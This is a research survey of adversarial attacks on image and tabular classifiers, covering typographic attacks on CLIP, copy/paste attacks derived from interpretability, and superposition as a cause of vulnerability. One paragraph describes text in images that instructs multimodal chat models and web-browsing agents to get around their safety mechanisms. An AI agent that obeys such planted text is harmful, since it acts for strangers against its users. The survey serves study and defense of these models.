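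Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about written words to the class token. They wrote a wrong label on ImageNet photographs and trained two probes on the class token at each layer, one to identify the object and the other the word. Accuracy for the object improved gradually through the layers. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and was above 99 percent at the last layer in every model they tested.

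They then took 10,000 photographs with very little text in them, added text at the bottom of each and measured how much of each head's attention went to that region. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored well above the rest. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, the researchers set each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They left a head's contribution at zero if that improved accuracy on attacked photographs, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by a full percentage point. They never removed more than 10.1 percent of the heads.

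Removing these heads raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs by up to 22 points. This result is partly circular, because Hufe and colleagues had chosen the heads by their effect on similar photographs. Their other results are more convincing. Removing the same heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three separate collections, which include photographs of objects with sticky notes on them. In another experiment, they left the heads in place and varied how much the heads attended to the picture. The attacks became more effective as attention shifted to the image patches and less effective as it shifted to the class token itself.

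Another finding supports the description of these heads as text detectors. The researchers had selected the highest-scoring head in one model using text they had added themselves. That head also attended strongly to the patches of some untouched ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright tags.

In a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions, writing a wrong diagnosis on the images reduced accuracy by up to 22 points, and removing the text heads recovered up to 19 of those points.

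Joseph and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a smaller CLIP model. They selected features that were more active on attacked photographs than on clean ones, along with features that pointed in similar directions. Setting these 495 features, out of 49,152, to zero lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. On one collection of objects with written labels, accuracy rose from 54 to 79 percent, but on two others it rose only from 66 to 72 percent and from 63 to 67 percent.

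CLIP can also be defended without an interpretation. Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui's Defense-Prefix trains an extra token to put before each label name in the text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged. In Joseph and colleagues' comparison, it did better than the sparse autoencoder on two of the three collections and slightly worse on the third. So a successful defense doesn't by itself show that anyone needed to understand the image encoder.

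Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, compared the approaches on five CLIP models. They identified text heads in two ways. In the first, they trained sparse features for each head and collected the pictures that activated each feature most. A feature for mallards activates on pictures that look alike, while a feature for text activates on pictures with nothing in common except writing, so heads whose features have dissimilar pictures are probably text heads. In the second, they added text to pictures and estimated how much the patches containing it contributed to each feature. The table gives the percentage of objects identified correctly, averaged over the five models.

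| Defense | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 (attacked) | Disentangling (attacked) | PAINT (attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Heads chosen by Hufe and colleagues' method | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by picture similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by contribution of text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

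The methods that look inside CLIP mostly do better, although Defense-Prefix beats Hufe and colleagues' method on one collection. Hufe and colleagues also reported somewhat higher scores for their method, using more data. Choosing heads well doesn't always require sparse features. Liu and colleagues' ranking of heads directly by how much their output depended on the text matched the measured effects of removing them better than the equivalent ranking based on sparse features did.

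They also tried to break their picture-similarity score, and it failed by a criterion they had fixed in advance. The score used CLIP to compare pictures. When the pictures all carried the same word, CLIP rated them as similar because of the word, so text features no longer stood out. With five different words, the correlation between a head's score and the effect of removing that head dropped from 0.61 to 0.17 in one model. The score worked again when they compared the same pictures using a model that had never been trained on text.

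Scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in the smaller of two models (a rank correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in the larger (0.79). These heads therefore seem to detect the shapes of writing, whether or not it means anything. In the smaller model, even a plain border around the picture produced a fairly similar ranking, so some of its supposed text heads may just attend to edges.

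A head that detects writing is quite different from a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. They could be parts of the same process, with some heads carrying the shapes of letters to the class token and later components linking those shapes to meanings. But the evidence for the heads and the evidence for the neurons come from different kinds of network, and removing the heads doesn't test whether any single neuron combines words with pictures. Removing the heads does confirm that written words affect CLIP's answer through a fairly small set of components, and that CLIP recognizes objects almost as well without those components.

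It's less clear where that process starts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes a defense for vision transformers that reduced the attack success rate from 39.1 to 2.8 percent for large text and from 39.4 to 1.6 percent for small text. Interventions in early layers also worked, which seems to conflict with the late rise that Hufe and colleagues found. This may be because their probes read only the class token, while early layers might already represent the writing in the patches.

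### Are newer models still vulnerable?

Written words can fool models of CLIP's type. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, writing on the picture lowered the undefended models' accuracy by 24 to 36 points. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that baseline models were 48.31 percent accurate on ImageNet photographs with a wrongly labeled sticker in the middle. Instructing the image encoder to ignore text made it more robust.

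Chat models that accept pictures usually combine an image encoder with a language model, which can use the patches as well as the class token. Hufe and colleagues warn that written words could still reach the language model through the patches after their method has blocked the route through the class token. Liu and colleagues found features for writing in the image encoders of three recent families of such chat models, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. These features respond to signs, menus, watermarks and product labels. They don't show that the models are easily fooled, because a chat model could describe both the apple and the words on its label.

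An older test, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), found that misleading text did distract two early chat models, LLaVA-v1.5 and InstructBLIP. Adding the words "unaffected by typographic texts" to the prompt improved LLaVA's answers. Recent work often studies a different danger, text that gives the model an instruction instead of a false label. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) examine text in images meant to get around a model's safety mechanisms, and report that vulnerability varies substantially between models. They are particularly concerned about agents that browse the web or operate a computer, since these constantly encounter text written by strangers. An agent that obeys such text has read it correctly, so a test with mislabeled apples wouldn't reveal the problem.

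## Which other attacks were worked out from a model's internals before they were tried?

Two years before the article on CLIP's neurons, Chris Olah and other researchers fooled an image classifier with an idea they got from looking inside it. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier labeled the image "great white shark". Several groups have since made copy/paste or other attacks in a similar way. The attacks differ in how much came from an interpretation and how much came from a computer search that tried things until something worked.

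### A baseball on a whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, which won an ImageNet competition in 2014. This network applies the same neurons to every part of a photograph, so each part gets its own list of activations. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and kept one randomly chosen list from each. An algorithm arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and used feature visualization to draw a picture of each average. An activation atlas is the resulting sheet of pictures, with fur in one region and beaches in another.

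They also wanted to know what the network uses to tell two similar labels apart. For this they estimated how much a list of activations *h* contributes to the score for a label *c*:

contribution = *h* · (gradient of the logit for *c* with respect to *h*).

This multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the score rises with that activation and adds up the results. An atlas comparing two labels places pictures that favor one label on the left and those that favor the other on the right.

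In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic that also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The network apparently used one detector for both locomotives and air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a detector on the shark side seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also to the red stitching on a baseball. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should push the answer toward "great white shark".

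A small baseball did change the answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". To see how this could happen, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the whale photograph scores 5 for "grey whale", 4 for "great white shark" and −3 for "baseball". A small baseball adds 2 to the shark score and 6 to the baseball score, making them 6 and 3, so "great white shark" scores highest. A baseball twice the size adds twice as much, making them 8 and 9, so "baseball" scores highest. The small baseball produces "great white shark" only because that label started just behind "grey whale", so attacks like this should work best between labels that already get similar scores.

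In a larger test, the team ran sets of ten patches on 1,000 photographs with the original label. The patches produced the intended label about 40 percent of the time, or about half the time if the researchers could pick the best corner and size. They compared each attack with a patch of random noise to make sure that the baseball wasn't just covering up the whale. Noise looks nothing like a real object, though, so pasting in randomly chosen objects would be a harder test of the idea that baseballs in particular resemble sharks' mouths.

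Carter and colleagues acknowledge that computer-optimized patches work far more reliably than theirs, and that a different method would probably be better at finding attacks systematically. They add that some comparisons suggested no attack and some pictures had no effect, but don't count these failures. Still, they say the atlas revealed these attacks before they knew to look for them.

One of their examples, adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan, worked less well. It did not lower the score for "frying pan" very much, although noodles appeared on the "wok" side of the comparison. Carter and colleagues point out that the noodle pictures were closer to the middle of the map than the other examples. This explanation came after the result, but somebody could easily turn it into a prediction by ranking 50 objects by their position on the map and checking whether the ranking matches their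 success rates.

### Igloos in a corridor

A person has to notice that part of an atlas looks like baseball stitching. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this step for a network that recognizes scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. They used photographs in which people had marked the pixels showing water, houses, the color blue and so on, with 1,105 concepts in all. For each neuron, they marked the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and looked for concepts that covered the same areas. They scored the match as

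IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them).

A search then joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. One neuron's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, but the longer formulas are still only rough descriptions of where the neurons are active. In a random sample of 128 neurons, the researchers judged that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated things.

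The neurons were in the last layer before the labels, so the weight connecting a neuron to a label shows how strongly the neuron supports it. To design an attack, the researchers picked a label, found a neuron with a large weight for it, and looked in the neuron's formula for something that didn't belong with that label. Then they added it to a photograph.

Mu and Andreas found that a neuron that supported "clean room" also detected ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photo of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The other networks they tested did not consistently make this mistake, which suggests that it came from this network and not from the training photographs. Another neuron supported "swimming hole" when it detected water that wasn't blue. Turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks, so the training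 photographs probably contained that bias. Someone who knew those photographs well might have predicted the change to "grotto" without examining a neuron, but it's much harder to see how they would have thought of the igloo.

Mu and Andreas also tried this on a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it made the answer "contradiction" more likely. Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and "The ladies are cooking", the model correctly judged that the second sentence follows from the first. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction". The right answer is "neither", since someone elsewhere might be cooking. The neuron wasn't really needed to find this attack, because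 other researchers had already found that "nobody" was among the words most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data.

Mu and Andreas report individual examples, without an overall success rate or a comparison with randomly chosen objects. They varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small. A cradle in a street, meant to produce "fire escape", was less reliable, and laundry machines on a forest path sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of the intended "viaduct".

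### Words that share a neuron

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated the production of the misleading images as well. They studied versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, where a single neuron's effect is hard to measure because its direct contribution to the output is negligible and removing it often changes little, as other neurons compensate.

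The researchers therefore measured a neuron's second-order effect, which is the part of its contribution that reaches the output through later attention heads. For a given picture, it is

Σ (activation at token *i*) × (attention from the class token to token *i*) × (a fixed direction),

where the sum covers all the tokens and all the later heads. Each head has its own fixed direction, which depends only on the network's weights.

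To compare this measure with ordinary ablation, they replaced the effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3 percent after ordinary ablation and 29.6 percent after they ablated only the second-order effects. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of pictures, and a single direction approximated it well.

CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so the researchers could approximate each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a few words. One neuron's words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". When a cabriolet activates this neuron, the output also moves toward "yacht", even if there is no water in the picture. The researchers use such overlaps to attack the model. Given two labels, such as a kind of ship and a kind of car, they look for words that share neurons with the wrong label,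 then generate pictures of the right object that also contain the things these words describe.

Gandelsman and colleagues report that this produced misleading pictures for a variety of classification tasks and fooled CLIP at a significant rate. They used the neurons to choose what to put in the pictures, so the attack follows fairly directly from the interpretation. But any added object can make a picture harder to classify. The attack supports the interpretation only if words that share a neuron with the wrong label work better than random words. They should also work better than the words most similar to that label, which anyone can find with CLIP's text encoder alone.

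### When an optimizer finds the attack

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, worked in the opposite order. A computer search first found something that fooled the classifier, and people then tried to interpret it. The search adjusted values inside an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. It pasted the result onto many different photographs and tried to minimize

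(penalty for missing the target label) + (penalty for fine, noisy patterns).

Feature-level patches often contain recognizable shapes, while a search that adjusts pixels directly tends to produce something closer to noise. As with other adversarial examples found by computer search, a patch's success is not in itself evidence for an interpretation.

These patches worked rather well. The researchers printed the ten best of 100 and photographed them beside real objects such as a banana and a toaster. The classifier's average confidence in the target label was 0.31, compared with 0.0024 when they digitally pasted ordinary pictures of the target onto photographs.

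The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies turned out to contain colored circles, so the researchers guessed that it associated a bee plus colorful balls with a fly. If so, a traffic light should work too. The classifier labeled one photograph a bee with 55 percent confidence. After the researchers pasted in a traffic light, it labeled the photograph a fly with 97 percent confidence.

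This tested their guess because the patches might have worked through subtle patterns that people don't notice, and a photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same patterns. But the published examples are highly selected. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried ten natural pictures and show results for only the six photographs out of 50 on which the attack worked best. Another attack, meant to make the model mistake traffic lights for flies, didn't cause the intended mistake.

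The optimizer found things that a simpler method missed. Its patches suggested that adding a blue object to a photograph of an Indian elephant would make the model answer "African elephant", and this worked. The researchers also generated pictures that maximized the score for each elephant separately, but these did not show that blue mattered. The optimizer had an advantage because it searched for whatever would change the model's answer on photographs of Indian elephants.

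*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) then automated the search. For each pair of labels, the program generates ten synthetic patches. From 265,457 natural pictures, it selects the 300 whose activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that the classifier might label as the target. It tries these on 50 photographs and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target the most. A person looks only at the final results and concludes, for instance, that adding a cat makes the classifier mistake an envelope for a carton.

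The researchers knew of nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers from earlier papers, including the ones from the activation atlas. The program found pictures that worked for all nine, and in most cases they showed objects similar to those in the original attacks. So it seems the baseball on the whale could have been found without an interpretation, although the atlas revealed it first.

In a larger experiment, they paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels with the five that the classifier most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural pictures the program kept, 6.9 percent produced the target label on at least half of the photographs. The researchers also cut pieces out of real photographs of the target and screened them in the same way, and 10.4 percent of these succeeded. An unrelated object was about two thirds as likely to succeed as a piece of the target. This comparison roughly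 indicates how strong the attacks are, but it doesn't show how much the synthetic patches helped. To measure that, the researchers would need to screen 300 random pictures for each pair and count how many of the best ten succeeded.

Attacks between unrelated labels were much harder. In a test of making ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural pictures succeeded on at least half of the photographs. This fits the earlier calculation with the whale, since "fire engine" starts far behind "cardigan". *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) also describes such attacks as possible but harder.

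### Attacks on models that classify rows of tables

Most of the attacks on images came from a strange association, such as igloos with clean rooms. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) instead began with a general description of how a model reaches its answers. A tabular foundation model receives a table in which some rows have labels, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predicts the missing labels without further training. The researchers studied three such models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, which are about equally accurate.

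Biloš and colleagues concluded that TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave as if they take a weighted vote. Attention in a late layer gives each labeled row a weight, and each label's score is the total weight of its rows. TabICLv2 seems to average its internal representations of all the rows with the same label into one "prototype" per label. It then chooses the label whose prototype is nearest to the new row. The researchers present these rules as simple descriptions that reproduce the models' answers, not as claims about their exact internal computations.

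Interventions supported the rules. When the researchers forced the relevant layer of TabPFNv2 to give every row equal weight, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always choosing the most common label. Applying the prototype rule to TabPFNv2's representations lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, and applying the voting rule to TabICLv2's representations lowered it by about 40.

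The rules also imply ways to make the models fail. Hub poisoning changes the labels of the rows that are closest on average to all the others, which should corrupt many votes if those rows get a lot of weight. Rank warp replaces every number in a column with its rank. This preserves the order of the rows but changes the distances between them, which should harm a model that chooses the nearest prototype.

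For example, suppose a table has one column. Four rows labeled A contain 1, 2, 3 and 4, three rows labeled B contain 12, 20 and 31, and the new row contains 11. The average is 2.5 for A and 21 for B. The new row is 8.5 away from A's average and 10 away from B's, so the answer is A. Now replace each number with its rank among all eight rows. A's average is still 2.5, B's is 7, and the new row becomes 5. It is now 2.5 away from A's average and only 2 away from B's, so the answer changes to B. A classifier that only checks whether a number is above or below a cutoff could give the same answer as before, because the order hasn't changed. (TabICLv2 averages internal representations instead of raw numbers, but those depend on the numbers it receives.)

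Biloš and colleagues tried eight changes on 24 tabular datasets. They also trained a small neural network from scratch on each altered dataset, to see how much the same change would hurt a model that uses neither rule. The table shows losses in percentage points of accuracy, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

| Change | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | Compared with the network trained from scratch |
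|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | 3.7* | 3.3* | 2.8* | larger losses, except for Mitra |
| Rank warp | 8.0* | 10.1* | 0.4 | larger losses, except for Mitra |
| Noise padding | 1.5* | 0.6 | 0.5 | no larger |
| Centroid injection | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no larger |
| Boundary poisoning | 1.7* | 1.2 | 1.5 | no larger |
| SVD burial | 8.3* | 5.0* | 8.9* | no larger |
| Cube warp | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | roughly half |
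| Soft-exponential warp | 2.2* | 2.3* | 2.5* | roughly half |

Rank warp lowered TabICLv2's performance by 10.1 points, as the prototype rule suggested it might, and the small network lost substantially less. The researchers had also specified one statistical test in advance, comparing rank warp and hub poisoning with cube warp and centroid injection. The first pair did more damage to both TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 (*p* < 0.001).

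But these attacks don't distinguish the two rules very well. Rank warp lowered TabPFNv2's score by 8.0 points, even though that model appears to vote. Mitra also appears to vote, and its score barely fell. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to Mitra's first processing step, which converts numbers to quantiles and so discards most of what rank warp would destroy. Anyone who knew about that step could have predicted Mitra's result without studying how it chooses a label. Hub poisoning did about as much damage to TabICLv2 as to TabPFNv2, which isn't too surprising, since wrong labels also shift the prototypes. The results are better evidence that both models depend on distances between rows than that one votes and the other uses prototypes.

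A few of the researchers' expectations were wrong. They expected centroid injection, which corrupts some of the labels, to hurt any flexible classifier, but it had no significant effect on any of the three models. They also expected the models to be mostly unaffected by smooth changes of scale. This was roughly true of the cube warp, but the soft-exponential warp caused a significant loss in all three.

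SVD burial, which reweights the directions in which the data vary most and least, damaged TabPFNv2 and Mitra more than any other change did. But it damaged the small network at least as much, so we can learn little from it about how TabPFNv2 or Mitra works.

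## Does the theory of superposition predict when image classifiers can be fooled?

The theory of superposition predicts when toy networks can be fooled, but in real image classifiers it has so far been better at predicting what a successful attack looks like than whether an attack will succeed. These attacks are imperceptible changes to an image, which a computer search can find without any interpretation. But superposition is a general theory of how networks store features, so it also predicts how vulnerable a network should be and which other networks the same attack should fool.

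### Three features in two dimensions

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of its activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first feature lowers the readings of the other two, an effect researchers call interference.

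Interference does little harm when most features are absent from most inputs. The network can replace the two negative readings with zero, which leaves the correct answer, and it can subtract a small amount from every reading to remove weak positive interference. Interference does more harm when several features are active together. If the first two are both at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5.

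An attacker can cause this on a large scale. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Pushing each of them up by 0.05 shifts the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although no single feature has changed much. Random pushes up or down would mostly cancel, typically shifting the reading by only about 0.05. So a network can handle ordinary noise well and still be easy to fool on purpose.

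### What the theory implied in 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. They attacked these networks by changing inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

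Elhage and colleagues also listed other things the theory might explain. Networks that resist attacks should be less accurate, because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. They might also be easier to interpret. Attacks should transfer between networks if networks arrange features according to which ones tend to occur together. Researchers had already observed all of this in image classifiers, so at that point the theory was mostly being fitted to known results. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to guess how much superposition matters in practice and noted that there were compelling theories that didn't involve it.

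In a brief test, training a network on attacked inputs (adversarial training) reduced superposition, but eliminating it entirely took attacks 80 percent as large as the input.

### Testing both directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested two predictions of the theory. Changing the amount of superposition in a network should change how robust it is, and making a network more robust should change its superposition.

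Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks that each squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions. To vary superposition, they changed how often the features were active, from always to 10 percent of the time. The rarer the features, the more superposition the networks used and the more vulnerable they were, apart from a striking dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the data, so the networks weren't all doing the same task. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect instead of producing it.

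To test the other direction, Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training with an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. The resulting networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally rare features, which largely confirmed what Elhage and colleagues had seen. These networks were also often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are more robust than others.

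Gorton and Lewis then turned to ResNet18, a real classifier trained on ImageNet. Nobody has a complete list of its features, so they couldn't count how many it has per dimension. They also had no way to change its superposition directly, so they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. As a stand-in for superposition, they measured how badly sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations, since more tightly packed features should be harder to separate. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions trained against increasingly large attacks. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, as predicted.

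Elhage and colleagues had published the idea behind this prediction three years earlier, so the prediction has a good claim to be novel. Gorton and Lewis appeal to Popper, arguing that a theory deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if somebody later finds another explanation. But another explanation was already available. Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore fragile patterns in its data. The network would then have fewer features to represent, and they would be easier for an autoencoder to separate, whether or not attacks work through interference. Researchers also already knew that robust networks have neurons that are easier to interpret, which makes the result less surprising.

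If attacks exploit interference, they should also activate many extra features. In the last stage of ResNet18, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis later fixed a plotting bug that had exaggerated the differences between clean and attacked images. They didn't count active features for random noise of equal size, so part of the increase could occur with any unusual input.

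### Which attacks should work, and on which networks?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) derived more specific predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which they first posted in October 2025. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they can check that an attack has changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

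Suppose an attacker wants to change the answer from class A to class B. The most efficient change to input *i* is proportional to

*v*ᵢ · (*w*_B − *w*_A),

where *v*ᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input, and *w*_A and *w*_B are the directions in which it reads the two classes. In this task, the network stores and reads each class in about the same direction. For example, let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and a third class C be (0.71, −0.71). Then *w*_B − *w*_A is (−1, 1), so the attacker should lower the evidence for A by 1, raise the evidence for B by 1 and lower the evidence for C by 1.41. The largest change is to a class that is neither the old answer nor the new one. If C were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the attack should leave it alone.

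The attacks that a search found had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with about zero for random directions. A close match was almost inevitable, because in a linear network like this one, the formula gives the direction in which the gap between the two scores grows fastest, and the search follows such directions. The match should be about as good in a network without superposition.

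The other toy results are more informative. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent with one class per dimension to 11.1 percent with four. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0 to 33.5 percent. In a separate test with a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Stevinson and colleagues also predicted when attacks would transfer. The formula depends only on dot products, so two networks that arrange their classes at the same angles should share the same best attacks, even if one arrangement is rotated. Whether networks learn the same angles should depend on the data. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes appeared in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When the data gave the classes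 a fixed circular order, with neighbors often appearing together, 98 percent transferred. Researchers had known for years that attacks often transfer, but they couldn't have predicted these differences from that alone.

### Narrowing an image classifier

Next they trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that each have one of ten labels, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. The directions in which this layer represents the labels should predict how an attack changes the scores of the eight labels other than the original and the target. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

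| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between labels | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The side effects matched the prediction well when the layer was narrow. Some of this agreement is expected, because in a two-dimensional layer, two numbers determine the changes in all ten scores. The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer when stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) made the network use fewer of its dimensions.

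The last column is more of a problem for the theory. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap between labels, but an attack still brought accuracy below 14 percent, so separating the labels gave the network almost no protection. Earlier layers, which this experiment didn't control, may still have plenty of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs did improve with width, from 50.2 to 77.2 percent. They claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and expect other causes to dominate in some networks.

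### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had proposed a different cause. A classifier will use any pattern that helps it, including ones people can't see. For example, a faint pattern might have an average strength of 0.02 in photographs of cats and −0.02 in photographs of dogs. It helps to tell them apart, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.04 can make a typical cat look like a dog to the classifier.

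Let *y* be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let *f*(*x*) be the strength of a feature in image *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Here the average is 0.02 before the attack and −0.02 after it, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

This account implies that a network could learn to recognize cats from altered photographs of dogs. Each photograph is changed imperceptibly so that an existing classifier labels it "cat", and it is given that label in a new training set. Every label looks wrong to a person, but if the changes contain real patterns that go with cats, a new network trained only on these images should recognize unaltered photographs of cats.

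With randomly chosen target labels, the new network reached 63.3 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". Anything the network learned from the visible dogs would mislead it on ordinary photographs, but it still reached 43.7 percent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 percent with random labels and 64.4 percent with fixed ones.

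Ilyas and colleagues published the prediction and the result together, but the result would be hard to explain if attacks were meaningless quirks of one network. They also trained five kinds of network on the relabeled images. The kinds that learned more from these images were fooled more often by attacks made for the original network, as the account implies.

Others soon questioned how much the relabeling experiment proves. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. Such traces can't easily explain the result in the version with fixed labels, where robust features mostly point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered photographs that were all mislabeled, and it also did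 well on the original test set. He regards the relabeling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. If he is right, random guessing was too low a baseline, and the experiment's success is weaker evidence for fragile patterns than it first appears.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed attacks that exploit flaws in one classifier rather than any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks don't transfer to other classifiers and that a network can't learn to classify well from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also treats these "adversarial bugs" as separate from attacks on non-robust features.

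### Telling the two accounts apart

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Robust networks might be less accurate because they ignore useful patterns or because they have less room for features. Attacks might transfer between networks because the networks learn the same patterns or because they arrange their features in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues edited photographs to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way was fairly robust. But the edited photographs leave fewer features to pack together, so superposition could explain that result too.

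Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the relabeling result, because an attack combines useful features that interfere with one another. In the earlier example with 100 overlapping features, the most efficient attack of a given overall size also raises the target feature, so a new network could learn something real about cats from it. But they offered this explanation six years after the result, and it's not obvious that such weak cat features could outweigh the visible dog in the version with fixed labels.

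The toy classifiers do distinguish between the accounts. When evidence for each class appears independently, the evidence for C carries no information about whether A or B has more. An attack that works by changing C therefore succeeds only because the network stores the classes in overlapping directions, not because it exploits a useful pattern in the data. Interference could also explain Nakkiran's attacks, since it can be specific to one network, as in the case where only 5 percent transferred. Researchers could check whether his attacks follow the overlaps in the network they fool.

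For real classifiers, the narrow-layer experiment is the closest to a direct comparison, because it changed the overlap between labels but kept the photographs the same. Vulnerability barely changed, which is easier to explain if the vulnerability comes from the photographs. A decisive test would reduce superposition throughout a real classifier without changing which patterns it learns, but nobody in this debate has found a way to do that yet.

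## Do features found in image models change their output as predicted?

When researchers switch off the units labeled "tree" in a network that generates pictures of churches, most of the trees disappear. In most steering results on image models, the output similarly changes in roughly the direction the label implies. But researchers have often picked the feature because of its effect on the output, which makes the result much less surprising. Labels are also less useful for predicting where an intervention will fail and what else it will change.

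### Trees, doors and the sky

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and a generator, which learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generators that each produce one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

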